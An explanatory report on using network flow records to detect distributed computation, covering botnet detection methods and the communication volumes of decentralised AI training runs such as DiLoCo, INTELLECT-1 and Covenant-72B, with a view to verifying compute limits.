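# Network traffic analysis as a way to detect distributed computation

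## What the network shows when machines work together

Network traffic analysis is the study of which computers exchange data, when, and how much, leaving aside what the messages contain. Intelligence services practised it first, and researchers on anonymous communication and computer security later took it up, according to the short history in *Detecting Coordinated Attacks with Traffic Analysis* (Borisov, 2010). The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, defines it in *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, 2013) as inference from such things as the amount, direction, timing and size of traffic, and adds that it works even when the parties encrypt their messages.

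Network traffic analysis could reveal distributed computation, in which many machines, often far apart, work on a single job. Criminals who run programs on other people's computers have reason to hide such work, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) might want to hide it to stay below a legal threshold on computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that an adversary could split a large training job among several small data centres that look harmless. The machines would still have to exchange data, which leaves traces on the networks that carry it.

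### Packets and flow records

A computer sends data over the internet in packets, small blocks that the receiving machine puts back together. Each packet has a payload and a header. The payload is the content, such as a piece of an email or a fraction of a second of video. The header holds the metadata needed for delivery, mainly the IP addresses of the sender and the receiver, which work roughly like postal addresses. Routers, the devices that pass packets from one network to the next, use the destination address to decide where to send each packet. The header also holds two port numbers, which match the packet to a particular program on each machine. Encryption scrambles the payload but must leave an address readable so that routers can deliver the packet.

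Storing every packet would take enormous space, so many routers keep summaries. Claise, Trammell and Aitken (2013), in *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol*, define a flow as a set of packets that pass one point in a network during a certain interval and have certain properties in common. Usually those properties are the two addresses, the two ports and the transport protocol. A flow record lists them and adds measurements such as the total number of bytes. IPFIX is the open standard for such records, and NetFlow, from the equipment maker Cisco, is the other common format. An invented record might look like this:

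| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | 203.0.113.25 | Where the packets came from |
| Destination address | 198.51.100.8 | Where they were going |
| Source port | 51514 | A temporary number for this one connection |
| Destination port | 443 | The usual port for encrypted web connections |
| Protocol | TCP | A set of delivery rules under which machines resend lost packets |
| Start | 02:10:04 | Time of the first packet |
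| End | 02:10:09 | Time of the last packet |
| Packets | 46 | Number of packets in the flow |
| Bytes | 51,200 | Their total size |

Something at the first address sent about 50 kilobytes to a server in five seconds, shortly after two in the morning, probably over an encrypted web connection. The record doesn't show what the data was, which could have been, for example, a photograph going to a backup service or a stolen password file. It also doesn't include the server's reply, which has its own record because a flow of this kind covers only one direction.

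### Where the records come from

What a recording device can capture depends on where it sits in the network. A home router handles every packet that enters or leaves the household, and its records can separate the laptop from the television, but they contain nothing about the neighbours. A company's gateway, which joins its internal network to the internet, can provide the same kind of records for hundreds or thousands of machines. Some governance researchers want to record traffic at this point. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a design for a secure device on a data centre's link to the outside world that would timestamp all the traffic and store a short digital fingerprint of it. The operator would later have to show that the declared work accounts for that traffic. This requires a known data centre and an operator who takes part.

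Traffic can also be recorded farther out, at the edge of the internet service provider (ISP), where customers' lines join the provider's network. Records from the edge cover many homes and firms, and the provider can match them to accounts. The backbone, beyond the edge, is the set of high-capacity links that carry traffic between regions and between providers. *DISCLOSURE* (Bilge, Balzarotti and colleagues, 2012) notes that large ISPs often collect NetFlow records across their backbones for auditing and performance monitoring, so the data may exist even where nobody planned to look for hidden computing. This wider coverage comes with less detail, because many providers record only a sample of the traffic. One very large ISP in that study kept one flow in ten thousand.

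Some patterns appear only when traffic is viewed across many machines. Borisov points out that when botnet members pass messages to one another without a central server, the group's communication is detectable even though each machine's local behaviour is unremarkable.

An IP address is also a poor way to identify a machine. *Issues with IP Address Sharing* (Ford, Boucadair and colleagues, 2011) explains that the router in a typical home translates the private addresses of all the devices inside into a single public one. An observer at the ISP's edge sees that one address whether the household runs one computer or a dozen. This is tolerable when searching for computation spread across many sites, since a dozen machines in one house still count as one site.

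Traffic is harder to attribute when the provider is the one sharing addresses. IPv4, the internet's older addressing system, has only about 4.3 billion addresses, so many ISPs now place numerous subscribers behind each public one. In *One IP address, many users*, an account of measurements at the network company Cloudflare, Giotsas and Fayed write that a single address may represent hundreds or even thousands of users. Records made outside the provider's network then combine traffic from unrelated people. The provider can separate them if it has kept its logs, but it needs the source port and the exact time as well as the address. Ford and colleagues warn that even a very small difference between two clocks can make it unclear which customer was using a port.

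This blurring already harms innocent users. Websites that use Cloudflare limited traffic from provider-shared addresses three times as often as traffic from other addresses, although the median share of automated requests was almost the same (4.8% versus 4.7%).

### Three kinds of dispersed work

A botnet is a set of compromised machines (bots) that one operator directs, usually without the owners' knowledge. The bots report to the operator and receive instructions through command-and-control traffic, often via a central server. In 2010 Borisov wrote that botnets contained thousands of machines, perhaps millions, and were the source of most spam and of attacks in which many machines flood one target. Most of the evidence on detecting coordinated machines comes from botnet research.

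In volunteer computing, owners consent to the use of their computers. Petals, one such project, invites people to *Run LLMs at home, BitTorrent-style*. Each volunteer loads part of a large language model and connects to others who serve the remaining parts, so together they can run a model that would not fit on any one of their computers.

Distributed AI training is newer. Training adjusts the billions of numbers, or parameters, that make up a model, and developers normally do it inside one data centre with very fast internal links. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters over the internet. The run lasted 40 days and used 330 contributor nodes (single machines or small groups of machines at one site), mostly consumer graphics processors. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times.

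Nodes training a model together must from time to time exchange and combine what they have learned, a step known as synchronisation. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 72 billion parameters whose nodes synchronised through commercial cloud storage. Each participant uploaded its own update and downloaded the others'. Flow records of that exchange would show many sites in contact with a storage company but not with each other.

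Both groups worked openly, so their runs are examples of dispersed training, not hidden training. The runs are also small compared with those used to train the largest models. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that this kind of training is growing about 20-fold a year, but forecasts that its developers are unlikely to gather as much computing power as the leading companies this decade.

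### The coordination signature

An investigator would look in the flow records for a coordination signature, which is a pattern in who communicates with whom, when and how much that suggests machines are working on a task somebody has divided among them. A single flow record can't be a signature, because a pattern takes many records, usually from many machines. Since the pattern only suggests a shared task, finding one is a reason to investigate further.

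A content signature, by contrast, is a known string of bytes, such as a fragment of a particular virus, that a scanner searches for inside the payload. The scanner needs readable content, and Borisov gives encryption as one reason this kind of traditional detection fails against modern attacks. A volume anomaly is far more traffic than usual. An office computer that copies its whole disk to a remote server overnight causes a large anomaly without coordinating with other machines. A bot may send too little traffic to cause one.

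A coordination signature also doesn't show what the machines are computing. Huitema (2013) notes in *Passive Traffic Analysis Threats and Defense* that frequent telephone calls among a few numbers reveal a close-knit group, but the group may be a family, a sports team, a circle of political opponents or, in rare cases, a criminal gang. Similarly, regular exchanges among forty sites might come from AI training or a weather simulation.

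The first of three cases that illustrate the definition is a video call among four colleagues. Their machines start exchanging data within about a minute of each other, send steady streams in both directions and stop together. There is a clear pattern in which machines communicate, when they do so and how much data they send, but nobody has divided any work among them, so the call falls outside the definition. An observer has some chance of recognising the call because, as Cooper notes, traffic analysis may reveal whether encrypted traffic is real-time communication or a bulk file transfer.

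Software updates are harder to distinguish from distributed computation. Overnight, a hundred thousand computers might contact the same few servers and each download a file of the same size. They share no task, because each would install the update even if the others did not exist. But flow records show only that many machines did the same thing at nearly the same time, not that they acted independently.

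A botnet with a central server meets the definition. Its operator divides a job such as a spam campaign among the bots, which contact the server at short intervals, day and night, in small exchanges of similar size. Bilge and colleagues built a detector on these regularities. They reasoned that bots behave alike because they run the same or nearly the same program, whereas the clients of an ordinary server vary with the habits of the people using them. Innocent automatic traffic, such as software updates, is a likely source of mistakes because it doesn't vary with people's habits either.

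### How to count the mistakes

The detection rate is the share of real targets that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Judging a detector requires both, since one that flagged everything would have a perfect detection rate. Bilge and colleagues report that their system found about 65% of botnet control servers at a false-positive rate of 1%. The 65% is a share of the servers already known to be controllers, because nobody can count how many unknown ones a detector misses.

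The usefulness of such a detector also depends on the base rate, which is how common real targets are among everything examined. Suppose an ISP runs a detector with those two rates on 100,000 servers, of which 100 control botnets. It flags 65 of the controllers and 1% of the 99,900 innocent servers, or 999, so only about 6% of the alarms are right. If 10,000 of the servers were controllers, the same detector would flag 6,500 of them and 900 innocent servers, and about 88% of the alarms would be right. Hidden computation is presumably rare among the things machines do on the internet, so any search for it is closer to the 6% case.

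### The argument

The case for finding hidden distributed work through its traffic has four premises.

1. Machines that share a computation must communicate with one another, directly or through an intermediary.
2. Their communication has a recognisable pattern in its partners, timing and volume.
3. An observer can tell that pattern from ordinary traffic, including innocent traffic that machines generate automatically.
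4. Somebody stands at a point in the network where the pattern is visible, and has permission to look.

The argument needs all four premises. If they hold, an investigator with the right flow records can detect the computation without reading any content. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) applies a version of this argument to AI developers who split a training run to stay below a regulatory threshold. Monitoring how much data a pool of computers exchanges, and which addresses it contacts, might expose the split, but this would be hard unless cloud providers shared information with one another, a condition that falls under the fourth premise.

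Supporters of traffic analysis can also claim that traffic is more reliable evidence than electricity use, meaning that flow records would detect the same hidden work at a higher rate than a power meter with the same false-positive rate. But power use can also reveal training, because hardware that trains a model repeats the same cycle of steps and its power draw rises and falls with the cycle. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), a passive meter outside the operator's control can pick up this rhythm when the machines train in step, and hiding it takes substantial resources, although other loads with a similar cycle also set off the meter.

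## How much data a dispersed computation must exchange

Machines working together on one job must receive instructions and return results, so the first premise holds in a trivial sense. Detection also depends on how much data they exchange. A job that needs one short message a day satisfies the premise but leaves almost nothing in the flow records for an investigator to use.

The communication-to-computation ratio is the number of bytes a machine sends and receives divided by the number of arithmetic operations it performs in the same period, conveniently expressed in bytes per billion operations. One data-centre chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so at one byte per billion operations it would exchange a megabyte every second, or 8 megabits per second (Mbit/s).

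Every dispersed computation has to exchange data to assign the work and return the results. The rest of the exchange happens during the work, when one machine can't continue without data that another has computed. Engineers can often reduce this part, and some jobs don't need it.

### Jobs that divide easily

An encryption key is a number, and the crudest way to find one is to try every possibility. A coordinator can give each machine a range of keys, and the machine only has to report whether the right key was in it. Suppose a machine tests a billion keys a second for a day, each test takes a thousand operations, and the machine's instructions and report are 100 bytes each. The machine exchanges 200 bytes for about 9 × 10^16 operations, or roughly two millionths of a byte per billion operations. Opening a web page usually moves thousands of times as much data as the machine exchanges that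 day. Cryptocurrency mining is a similar search, although miners report far more often.

Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move, also splits its work into parts that don't need to communicate with one another. A volunteer's machine downloads a description of a protein, simulates a stretch of its motion and uploads the result. These files are larger than a yes-or-no answer because they describe many atoms' positions, but the machine computes for a long time between transfers. Such jobs can be very large. Epoch AI puts the project's peak at 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time.

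Factoring a large number means finding the primes that multiply to give it, and RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of doing so. One stage of the work is easy to divide among computers, and another is not. The usual methods look for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the number. For example, dividing 41² by 1649 leaves a remainder of 32, and dividing 43² leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80². Since 41 × 43 leaves 114, the squares of 114 and 80 leave the same remainder. The difference between 114 and 80 is 34, which shares the factor 17 with 1649, so 1649 = 17 × 97.

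One machine could have found the 32 and another the 200 without communicating. This search for useful remainders is called the sieving stage, and a coordinator can spread it over as many machines as are available. The machines do have to send what they find to central storage, which adds up to a great deal of data when the number being factored is large.

The matrix stage then finds a combination of remainders whose product is a square by solving a very large system of equations. The usual methods repeatedly multiply the same matrix by a list of numbers, and each multiplication needs the complete result of the previous one. Machines that divided the matrix among themselves would have to exchange parts of that result at every repetition.

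Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs*, which factors numbers on graphics processors (GPUs), handled the two stages this way. It factored RSA-155, a 155-digit number from a public list of challenges, with 64 GPUs sieving in parallel and a single GPU for the matrix. The whole job took about 700 GPU-hours.

In flow records, dispersed sieving would look like many sites uploading to one place and never contacting each other. The matrix stage might leave no trace on the internet, because it exchanges so much data that there is good reason to keep it inside one machine or building. So a high ratio doesn't necessarily make a computation easier to detect from outside, since it may mean that nobody disperses the computation.

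### Lower bounds

Communication complexity is the study of the minimum number of bits that parties must exchange to solve a problem together. The computer scientist Andrew Yao introduced it in 1979. In his model, two parties each hold half of the input and can compute as much as they like, and only the bits they exchange are counted.

Suppose two parties each hold a string of a million zeros and ones. If one party wants to know whether the total number of ones is odd, a single bit from the other is enough. To be certain whether the two strings are identical, they must exchange about a million bits in the worst case. If they accept a tiny chance of error, a few dozen bits will do. The minimum depends heavily on the question and on how much error the parties tolerate. This is relevant to AI training, which only aims at a good enough answer.

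Arjevani and Shamir (2015), in *Communication Complexity of Distributed Convex Learning and Optimization*, proved a lower bound for a problem closer to training. Several machines each hold their own data and want to find the settings of *d* parameters that fit all the data best. They work in rounds. In each round a machine may compute without limit, and then it broadcasts a message about as long as a list of *d* numbers. For misfit functions shaped like smooth bowls, the number of rounds grows at least in proportion to

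√(δ/λ) × log(1/ε)

Here ε is the acceptable error, and δ measures how much the machines' individual functions differ, from 0 if they are the same to about 1 if they are unrelated. λ is the bowl's curvature in its flattest direction relative to its steepest. When λ is small, the bowl is long and narrow, and its lowest point is hard to find.

If λ = 0.0001 and the accuracy makes the logarithm about 7, the exact form of the theorem gives a minimum of about 170 rounds for nearly unrelated functions and about 15 for δ = 0.01. More local computing can't lower either number. With δ = 0, the machines need no exchange, because any one of them can find the answer alone.

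The result covers a broad class of algorithms, though not every conceivable one, and concerns the hardest cases the mathematicians could construct. Arjevani and Shamir point out that it doesn't apply when developers divide the data among the machines at random, which is natural in AI training. Another limit is that the misfit functions of neural networks aren't bowl-shaped. The theorem establishes that some shared problems require repeated exchange however powerful the machines are, but AI training may not be one of them. One has to look at the methods developers actually use to find out how much nodes exchange in training.

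### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, every node holds a complete copy of the model and processes different data. At each step, every node computes a gradient, a list with one suggested adjustment for every parameter. The nodes average their gradients, adjust their copies by the average and begin the next step with identical models. Each node therefore has to send and receive a full-length list at every step.

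The average traffic of a node follows from this:

average rate = 2 × parameters × bits per parameter ÷ (compression × interval)

The 2 is there because the nodes both send and receive. Compression is the factor by which the nodes shrink the list, and the interval is the time between synchronisations.

The same formula gives the shortest interval between updates that a given connection allows. Epoch AI considers training a model like DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters, over a 60 Mbit/s line, a typical upload speed for consumers. If a node sends and then receives an uncompressed 32-bit adjustment for each parameter, it transfers about 43 trillion bits per update, which takes a little over eight days. DeepSeek v3 needed around 235,000 updates, so training would take about 5,000 years. Sending and receiving at the same time would halve that, but training would still take more than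 2,500 years.

### Low-communication training

Low-communication training has removed most of this obstacle. Nodes work independently for many steps between synchronisations or compress the data they exchange, and usually do both.

The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication. Each node trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps without communicating with the other nodes. It then subtracts its new parameters from those it started with, and the nodes average these differences. A second optimiser applies the average to the shared model, using momentum to carry over part of the direction of earlier updates. All the nodes start the next round from the resulting model.

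*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested infrequent synchronisation on small models with 60 to 400 million parameters. In the main experiment, eight nodes synchronised every 500 steps and so exchanged 500 times less data than in data parallelism. The results were measured in perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, against 15.30 for conventional training with the same amount of data and computation. However, perplexity rose by 2.9% when the nodes synchronised every 1,000 steps instead of every 50.

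The quality of the result also falls as nodes are added. Epoch AI estimates from later measurements that going from one node to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computation. If each further eightfold increase had the same proportional effect, 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much computation as a single data centre to reach the same result.

A little over a year later, Google researchers refined the method in three ways (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025, *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*). Nodes synchronise one fragment of the model at a time, continue training while the data travels, and send each adjustment using only 4 bits. The researchers trained a model of a billion parameters on 250 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The new method exchanged 11 terabytes of data, while conventional training would have exchanged 4,418. The resulting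 model predicted text as well as a conventionally trained one. It scored slightly better on two benchmarks and worse on the third, a set of school science questions (41.9% against 44.2%).

The main tests used only two nodes, so they are weak evidence of how the method would perform on a network of hundreds. One of the three changes, letting nodes train while data is in transit, may also be fragile. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reimplemented only that change and tried it on a model of 1.5 billion parameters. Training broke down after about 900 steps, and after about 500 with the settings that the original paper recommends. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* concludes that sending the model in fragments is probably what keeps the full method stable.

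Sending the data in fragments matters as much to somebody watching the network as reducing the total. In the billion-parameter test, it cut the peak rate eightfold by making the transfers smaller and more frequent.

### INTELLECT-1

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes the first run to take DiLoCo to ten billion parameters. The run trained a model on a trillion tokens with up to 14 nodes on three continents. Each node had eight Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. It worked alone for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes, and then exchanged its update at 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, so an update was 10 gigabytes.

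The report gives inconsistent figures for how long the exchange took. Its introduction gives 1 to 7 minutes, but its detailed measurements give a median of 103 seconds between American nodes and 469 seconds when nodes in Europe and Asia took part. If the exchange takes 7 minutes, a full round lasts 45 minutes and the formula gives 59 Mbit/s, or about 30 Mbit/s in each direction. The rate in each direction is 34 Mbit/s for 103 seconds and 29 Mbit/s for 469 seconds, so the discrepancy barely affects the result.

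How the nodes combined their updates makes a bigger difference. In a ring all-reduce, each node passes pieces of its update to the next node around a ring. The pieces go around once so the nodes can add them up, and again so every node gets the totals. A node in a ring of 14 sends about 19 gigabytes, almost twice the size of the update, and receives as much. That raises the average to around 55 Mbit/s each way, so 30 Mbit/s is better understood as a minimum.

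Traffic also varied over time, which an average does not show. For 38 minutes a node kept its processors busy, and drew power accordingly, without synchronising. During this time it sent a short heartbeat message every two seconds to show that it was still running, and a background process kept measuring the connection speeds between nodes. The node then transferred data at roughly 300 Mbit/s for close to eight minutes, based on the global figures. A node that joined late had to download the current state of the training from another node, which took between half an hour and an hour.

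INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Meta's LLaMA-13B, which is somewhat larger and was trained in a data centre on the same number of tokens, scored 46.9%, and the smaller LLaMA-7B scored 35.1%. The models also differed in size and training text, so the gap between INTELLECT-1 and LLaMA-13B can't be attributed entirely to infrequent synchronisation.

### Covenant-72B

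Covenant-72B, whose nodes synchronised through cloud storage, had seven times as many parameters and used much stronger compression. Lidin and colleagues divided each update into blocks of 4,096 values, and each node sent only the 64 largest values in each block. Each value sent took 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position in the block. This reduced a block from 131,072 bits at full precision to 896, which is 146 times smaller. The node kept what it hadn't sent and added it to later updates, so little was permanently lost.

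For 72 billion parameters, this reduces 288 gigabytes to about 2. Each round consisted of 20 minutes of computation (30 steps) and 70 seconds of exchange, so a node uploaded at an average of about 12 Mbit/s. That is less than half the minimum rate for INTELLECT-1, even though INTELLECT-1 is a much smaller model.

The formula underestimates downloads here because it assumes that a node receives one combined update. Each node instead downloaded the separate updates of every participant the system had selected for that round, 17 on average. These came to about 33 gigabytes, or 210 Mbit/s averaged over the round. The training text was much smaller, since each node processed about 12 million tokens per round, or around 50 megabytes at four bytes per token.

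These volumes are too large to transfer in the 70 seconds at the assumed connection speeds in the paper, which are at most 110 Mbit/s up and 500 Mbit/s down. The uploads would take more than two minutes and the downloads about nine. Either the participants had faster connections, or part of the transfer happened outside the 70 seconds.

Covenant-72B was close in quality to LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it on almost twice as many tokens. It scored higher on MMLU (67.1% against 65.6%) and lower on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning (80.6% against 84.3%). Lidin and colleagues attribute the weaker scores mainly to differences in data and training recipe. They may be right, but they didn't train the same model in a data centre for comparison, so it isn't known how much the compression affected quality.

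Together, such methods would cut the transfer time for the 671-billion-parameter model over a 60 Mbit/s line from 5,000 years to about 15 months, with 146-fold compression and 30 steps between synchronisations. This assumes that each node receives a single combined update and that the compression works as well on a model of that size as it has on smaller ones.

### The ratios compared

The table gives approximate ratios for these jobs. For INTELLECT-1, the number of operations is based on eight chips running at the reported 36% of their top speed. For Covenant-72B, it is based on the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter per token.

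| Job | Data exchanged | Bytes per billion operations |
|---|---|---|
| Key search (invented example) | 200 bytes per node per day | 0.000002 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 to 19 GB each way per node every 45 minutes | 3 to 5 |
| Streaming DiLoCo, 1 billion parameters | 11 TB over the whole run | 6 |
| Covenant-72B | 2 GB up and 33 GB down per node every 21 minutes | 7 |
| Conventional training of the same 1-billion-parameter model | 4,418 TB over the whole run | 2,300 |

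The three low-communication runs exchange surprisingly similar amounts of data, given how much their designs differ. They need several hundred times less exchange than conventional training but more than a million times as much as the key search, so AI training still communicates a lot by the standards of dispersed computing.

A low ratio doesn't guarantee a low rate, because a faster node finishes its steps sooner and has to synchronise more often. A step in INTELLECT-1 took about 23 seconds. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Google researchers modelled a system with one-second steps. They calculated that training a five-billion-parameter model would need 0.84 gigabits per second to keep the processors busy 95% of the time, compared with 198 for conventional training. Even the lower figure is many times INTELLECT-1's average rate, for a model half the size.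 Their design also changes who communicates with whom. Each group of chips sends a short status message to a central synchroniser after every step, and the synchroniser fetches fragments from whichever groups are ready, without waiting for the rest.

Model parallelism, another way of dividing the work, produces different traffic because each node holds only part of the model and must pass intermediate results to other nodes at every step. Epoch AI notes that computation grows with the square of a model's width, while communication grows only in proportion to the width, so wider models exchange less data per unit of computation.

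Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its scores, is even better suited to scattered machines. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a model of 32 billion parameters this way over an open network. Most of the work is generating attempts, which a node can do with a slightly outdated copy of the model. The node occasionally downloads new parameters (64 gigabytes, at 16 bits each) and returns text, which is much smaller. A search for nodes that send and receive similar amounts of data would miss this kind of training.

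### How large the runs have become

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations, about a thousandth of its estimate for Grok 4, one of the largest models at the time. Covenant-72B, which its developers described in March 2026 as the largest run of its kind, falls within that range at nearly 5 × 10^23, assuming six operations per parameter for each training token. Computation for the largest conventional runs has been growing about fivefold a year. If that pace continued through 2026, the largest runs of late 2026 probably use thousands of times as much computation as Covenant-72B did.

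If both trends continued, the 20-fold annual growth of dispersed training would close a thousandfold gap in five or six years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, citing the supply of machines rather than bandwidth, which it expects to be manageable. The biggest active network it found was running at 9 × 10^17 operations a second, about 300 times slower than a leading data centre and well below the peak of Folding@home. A network as powerful as Folding@home at its peak would perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days of training, comparable to GPT-4's training. A hidden project would presumably find it harder to recruit machines because it couldn't advertise.

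### What the first premise guarantees

A node that contributes to a shared model must send its contribution at least once. In the extreme case, the nodes would train separately and average their models once at the end, which is DiLoCo with a single synchronisation. For ten billion parameters at 8 bits each, that is one 10-gigabyte transfer in each direction over the entire run. Douillard and colleagues regard a single exchange at the end as inferior to synchronising along the way, and no large run has worked like this. However, the quality of the resulting model is what limits how rarely nodes can synchronise, and that limit could change.

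The first premise therefore guarantees that nodes have some contact with a coordinator or an intermediary and transfer some results. It doesn't guarantee that they contact each other, as Covenant-72B and the sieving stage of factoring both show, or that they exchange enough data to stand out. Training over the internet currently involves gigabytes per node every hour, but that volume reflects the methods of 2024 to 2026, and the lower bounds for bowl-shaped problems don't guarantee that it will stay so high.

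## How traffic to a central controller reveals a botnet

The second premise, that machines working together communicate in a recognisable pattern, holds best for botnets with a central server, because every bot has to contact the same controller, usually many times a day, and runs much the same program. Botnets without a controller, whose members pass commands to one another, leave a different pattern in the flow records.

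### Why control traffic looks the way it does

The bots in a centrally controlled botnet all connect to the controller, forming a star network. In flow records, these connections appear as many source addresses with the same destination address and port. A company's gateway records only the connections that begin inside the company, which may be two or three of the botnet's thousands.

Operators send commands to their bots in two ways, which *BotSniffer* (Gu, Zhang and Lee, 2008) calls push and pull. With push, the bots keep a connection open and wait for commands. Many early botnets did this over Internet Relay Chat (IRC), a text-chat system that passes each message to everyone in a channel. With pull, the operator leaves commands in a file on a web server, and the bots read it at intervals. One bot mentioned in the paper requested its file every five seconds.

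Bots have to open the connections to their controller themselves. *BotFinder* (Tegeler, Fu and colleagues, 2012) explains that many infected computers share an address with others behind a router, and that a server outside often can't open a connection to them. An operator who wants the botnet to react quickly therefore needs the bots to contact the controller often. Most of the time there is no new command, so the bot sends the same short request and gets the same short answer. The requests tend to stay the same length even when the answers vary, for example when the server sends a new list of addresses to spam.

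The timing is regular because a timer in the program triggers each contact. Security researchers call this beaconing. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) examines recorded traffic from three Windows computers, one of them infected with a malicious program called IcedID. The infected computer contacted its server about every 302 seconds, varying by less than a second, in at least 69 sessions over nearly six hours. A search for heavy traffic would have picked out the uninfected computers instead, because they produced much larger bursts during routine log-ins to the local network.

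### One machine over time, or many at once

Detectors can look for this pattern in two ways. Vertical correlation follows one machine over time and searches its traffic for signs of infection, such as beaconing. Horizontal correlation compares many machines and searches for several that behave alike.

A vertical detector can find a lone infected laptop, but its findings are weak evidence of shared work. A machine that reports to a server every five minutes might be that server's only client, so an investigator who detects this beaconing still has to find out whether other machines report to the same server. Horizontal correlation, as Tegeler and colleagues point out, can't work unless at least two members of the group are inside the monitored network, which is a serious restriction for a small company but a minor one for a large ISP.

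### The AT&T method

*Wide-scale Botnet Detection and Characterization*, a 2007 paper by Karasaridis, Rexroad and Hoeflin of AT&T, describes a method that used both kinds of correlation on traffic summaries from a very large provider's network.

The method starts with machines that other detectors have flagged for scanning the internet for weak targets, sending spam or taking part in attacks. It then searches their flow records for hubs, which are remote servers that many of them contact. Popularity alone is weak evidence that a hub controls a botnet. If 80 of 100 suspicious machines contact a search engine, about the same share of healthy machines probably do too. It is much more suspicious if 30 of them contact an obscure address on an unusual port.

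The next step measures how far each hub's traffic lies from a model of IRC control traffic. The standard way to write such a distance is

d = √( Σ ((xᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ)² )

Here xᵢ is the hub's value for one measurement (such as packets per flow), mᵢ is the typical value in the model, and sᵢ is how much that value normally varies. Suppose the model has 6 packets per flow, give or take 2, and 80 bytes per packet, give or take 20. A hub with 8 packets per flow and 90 bytes per packet has a distance of √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.1. A video server with 2,000 packets per flow and 1,200 bytes per packet has a distance of nearly 1,000.

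The method also tests for periodicity. In an example from Karasaridis and colleagues, a machine's contacts are 94, 90, 93 and 90 seconds apart, with some gaps of about 180 seconds where a contact is missing. Each longer gap is about twice the length of the others, so it counts as two periods. If there are two longer gaps of exactly 180 seconds, the six gaps total 727 seconds and cover eight periods of about 91 seconds each. A plain average of the six gaps would be 121 seconds, which matches none of them. A detector for backbone traffic has to allow for missing contacts because sampling leaves many of them out of the records.

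The AT&T researchers checked their alarms by examining the content of the suspected control traffic, and reported a false-positive rate below 2%. Since they followed up alarms, this appears to be the share of alarms that were wrong, not the share of innocent servers flagged. If so, the result is very good, but it doesn't account for any botnets the method missed.

The method probably works largely because it starts with a list of servers contacted by many machines already known to send spam or scan other machines. Controllers are far more common among these servers than among servers in general, so the base rate is high before the traffic model is applied. An investigator looking for hidden computation would have no such list and would have to start with everybody's traffic, because nodes that train a model or search for an encryption key have no reason to send spam or scan strangers' machines.

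The method also depended on a known profile of IRC traffic, as *BotMiner* (Gu, Perdisci and colleagues, 2008) observes, and by then quite a few botnets had begun to use web protocols instead.

### BotFinder

BotFinder, the 2012 system, learns its traffic models from examples. Tegeler and colleagues took six families of malicious program, ran an average of 32 samples of each on virtual computers for a day or two, and recorded the traffic. They divided it into traces. A trace is the sequence of contacts between two addresses on one port. BotFinder reduces each trace to five features, and a model lists the values that are typical of a family. Tegeler and colleagues give this example for Dedler, a family that sends spam:

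| Feature | Values that suggest Dedler |
|---|---|
| Average time between contacts | 850 or 2,100 seconds |
| Average duration of a contact | 0.2 or 10 seconds |
| Average data received by the bot | 51 kilobytes |
| Average data sent by the bot | 140 bytes |
| Strongest frequency in the contact times | 0.0012 or 0.04 hertz (about every 14 minutes or every 25 seconds) |

To compute the last feature, BotFinder turns the trace into a string of ones and zeros, with a one wherever a contact starts. A Fourier transform then breaks this signal down into waves of different frequencies and measures the strength of each. BotFinder keeps the frequency of the strongest wave.

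The transform can reveal a rhythm that an average hides. Suppose a bot calls its server every ten minutes, but the computer is on for only eight hours a day. The bot makes 48 contacts a day, so the average interval is 30 minutes, although no two consecutive contacts are 30 minutes apart. The transform still detects the ten-minute rhythm because a ten-minute wave fits the contacts within each day. For four of the six families, the transform was the most useful of the five features.

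Tegeler and colleagues trained BotFinder on 70% of the bot traces and tested it on the rest, mixed with 84 days of traffic from a computer lab with about 80 machines. BotFinder detected 77% of the samples at a false-positive rate of 0.0005%. A more lenient threshold raised detection above 90% but also raised the false-positive rate above 1%. When they processed the lab traffic one day at a time, as an administrator might, they got 14 false alarms over the 84 days.

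Detection rates varied widely by malware family. BotFinder detected every sample of Banbra, which contacts its server very regularly, and between 81% and 87% of Sasfis, Blackenergy and Pushdo samples. It detected 63% of Dedler samples and only 49% of Bifrose, whose traffic was more varied. BotFinder also has no model for a family it hasn't seen. It missed another malicious program that researchers had run in the lab, but BotHunter, an older detector that reads the content of packets, detected it.

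Tegeler and colleagues then applied BotFinder to 37 days of NetFlow records from a large ISP, covering more than 25 billion flows and about a million machines. It raised 542 alarms, roughly 15 a day, which is few enough for a person to follow up. In 302 cases (56%), the address at the other end was on a public blacklist of malicious servers. In 46 cases it belonged to Apple, and these were presumably false alarms. Many of the other addresses belonged to companies that rent out servers, whose customers may or may not be malicious.

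Nobody knew how many machines on the ISP's network were infected, so this test can't provide a detection rate. If the lab's false-positive rate of 0.0005% held, about 150 of the roughly 30 million traces long enough to analyse would have raised false alarms, more than a quarter of all the alarms. That is compatible with the blacklist comparison, which left 240 alarms unconfirmed.

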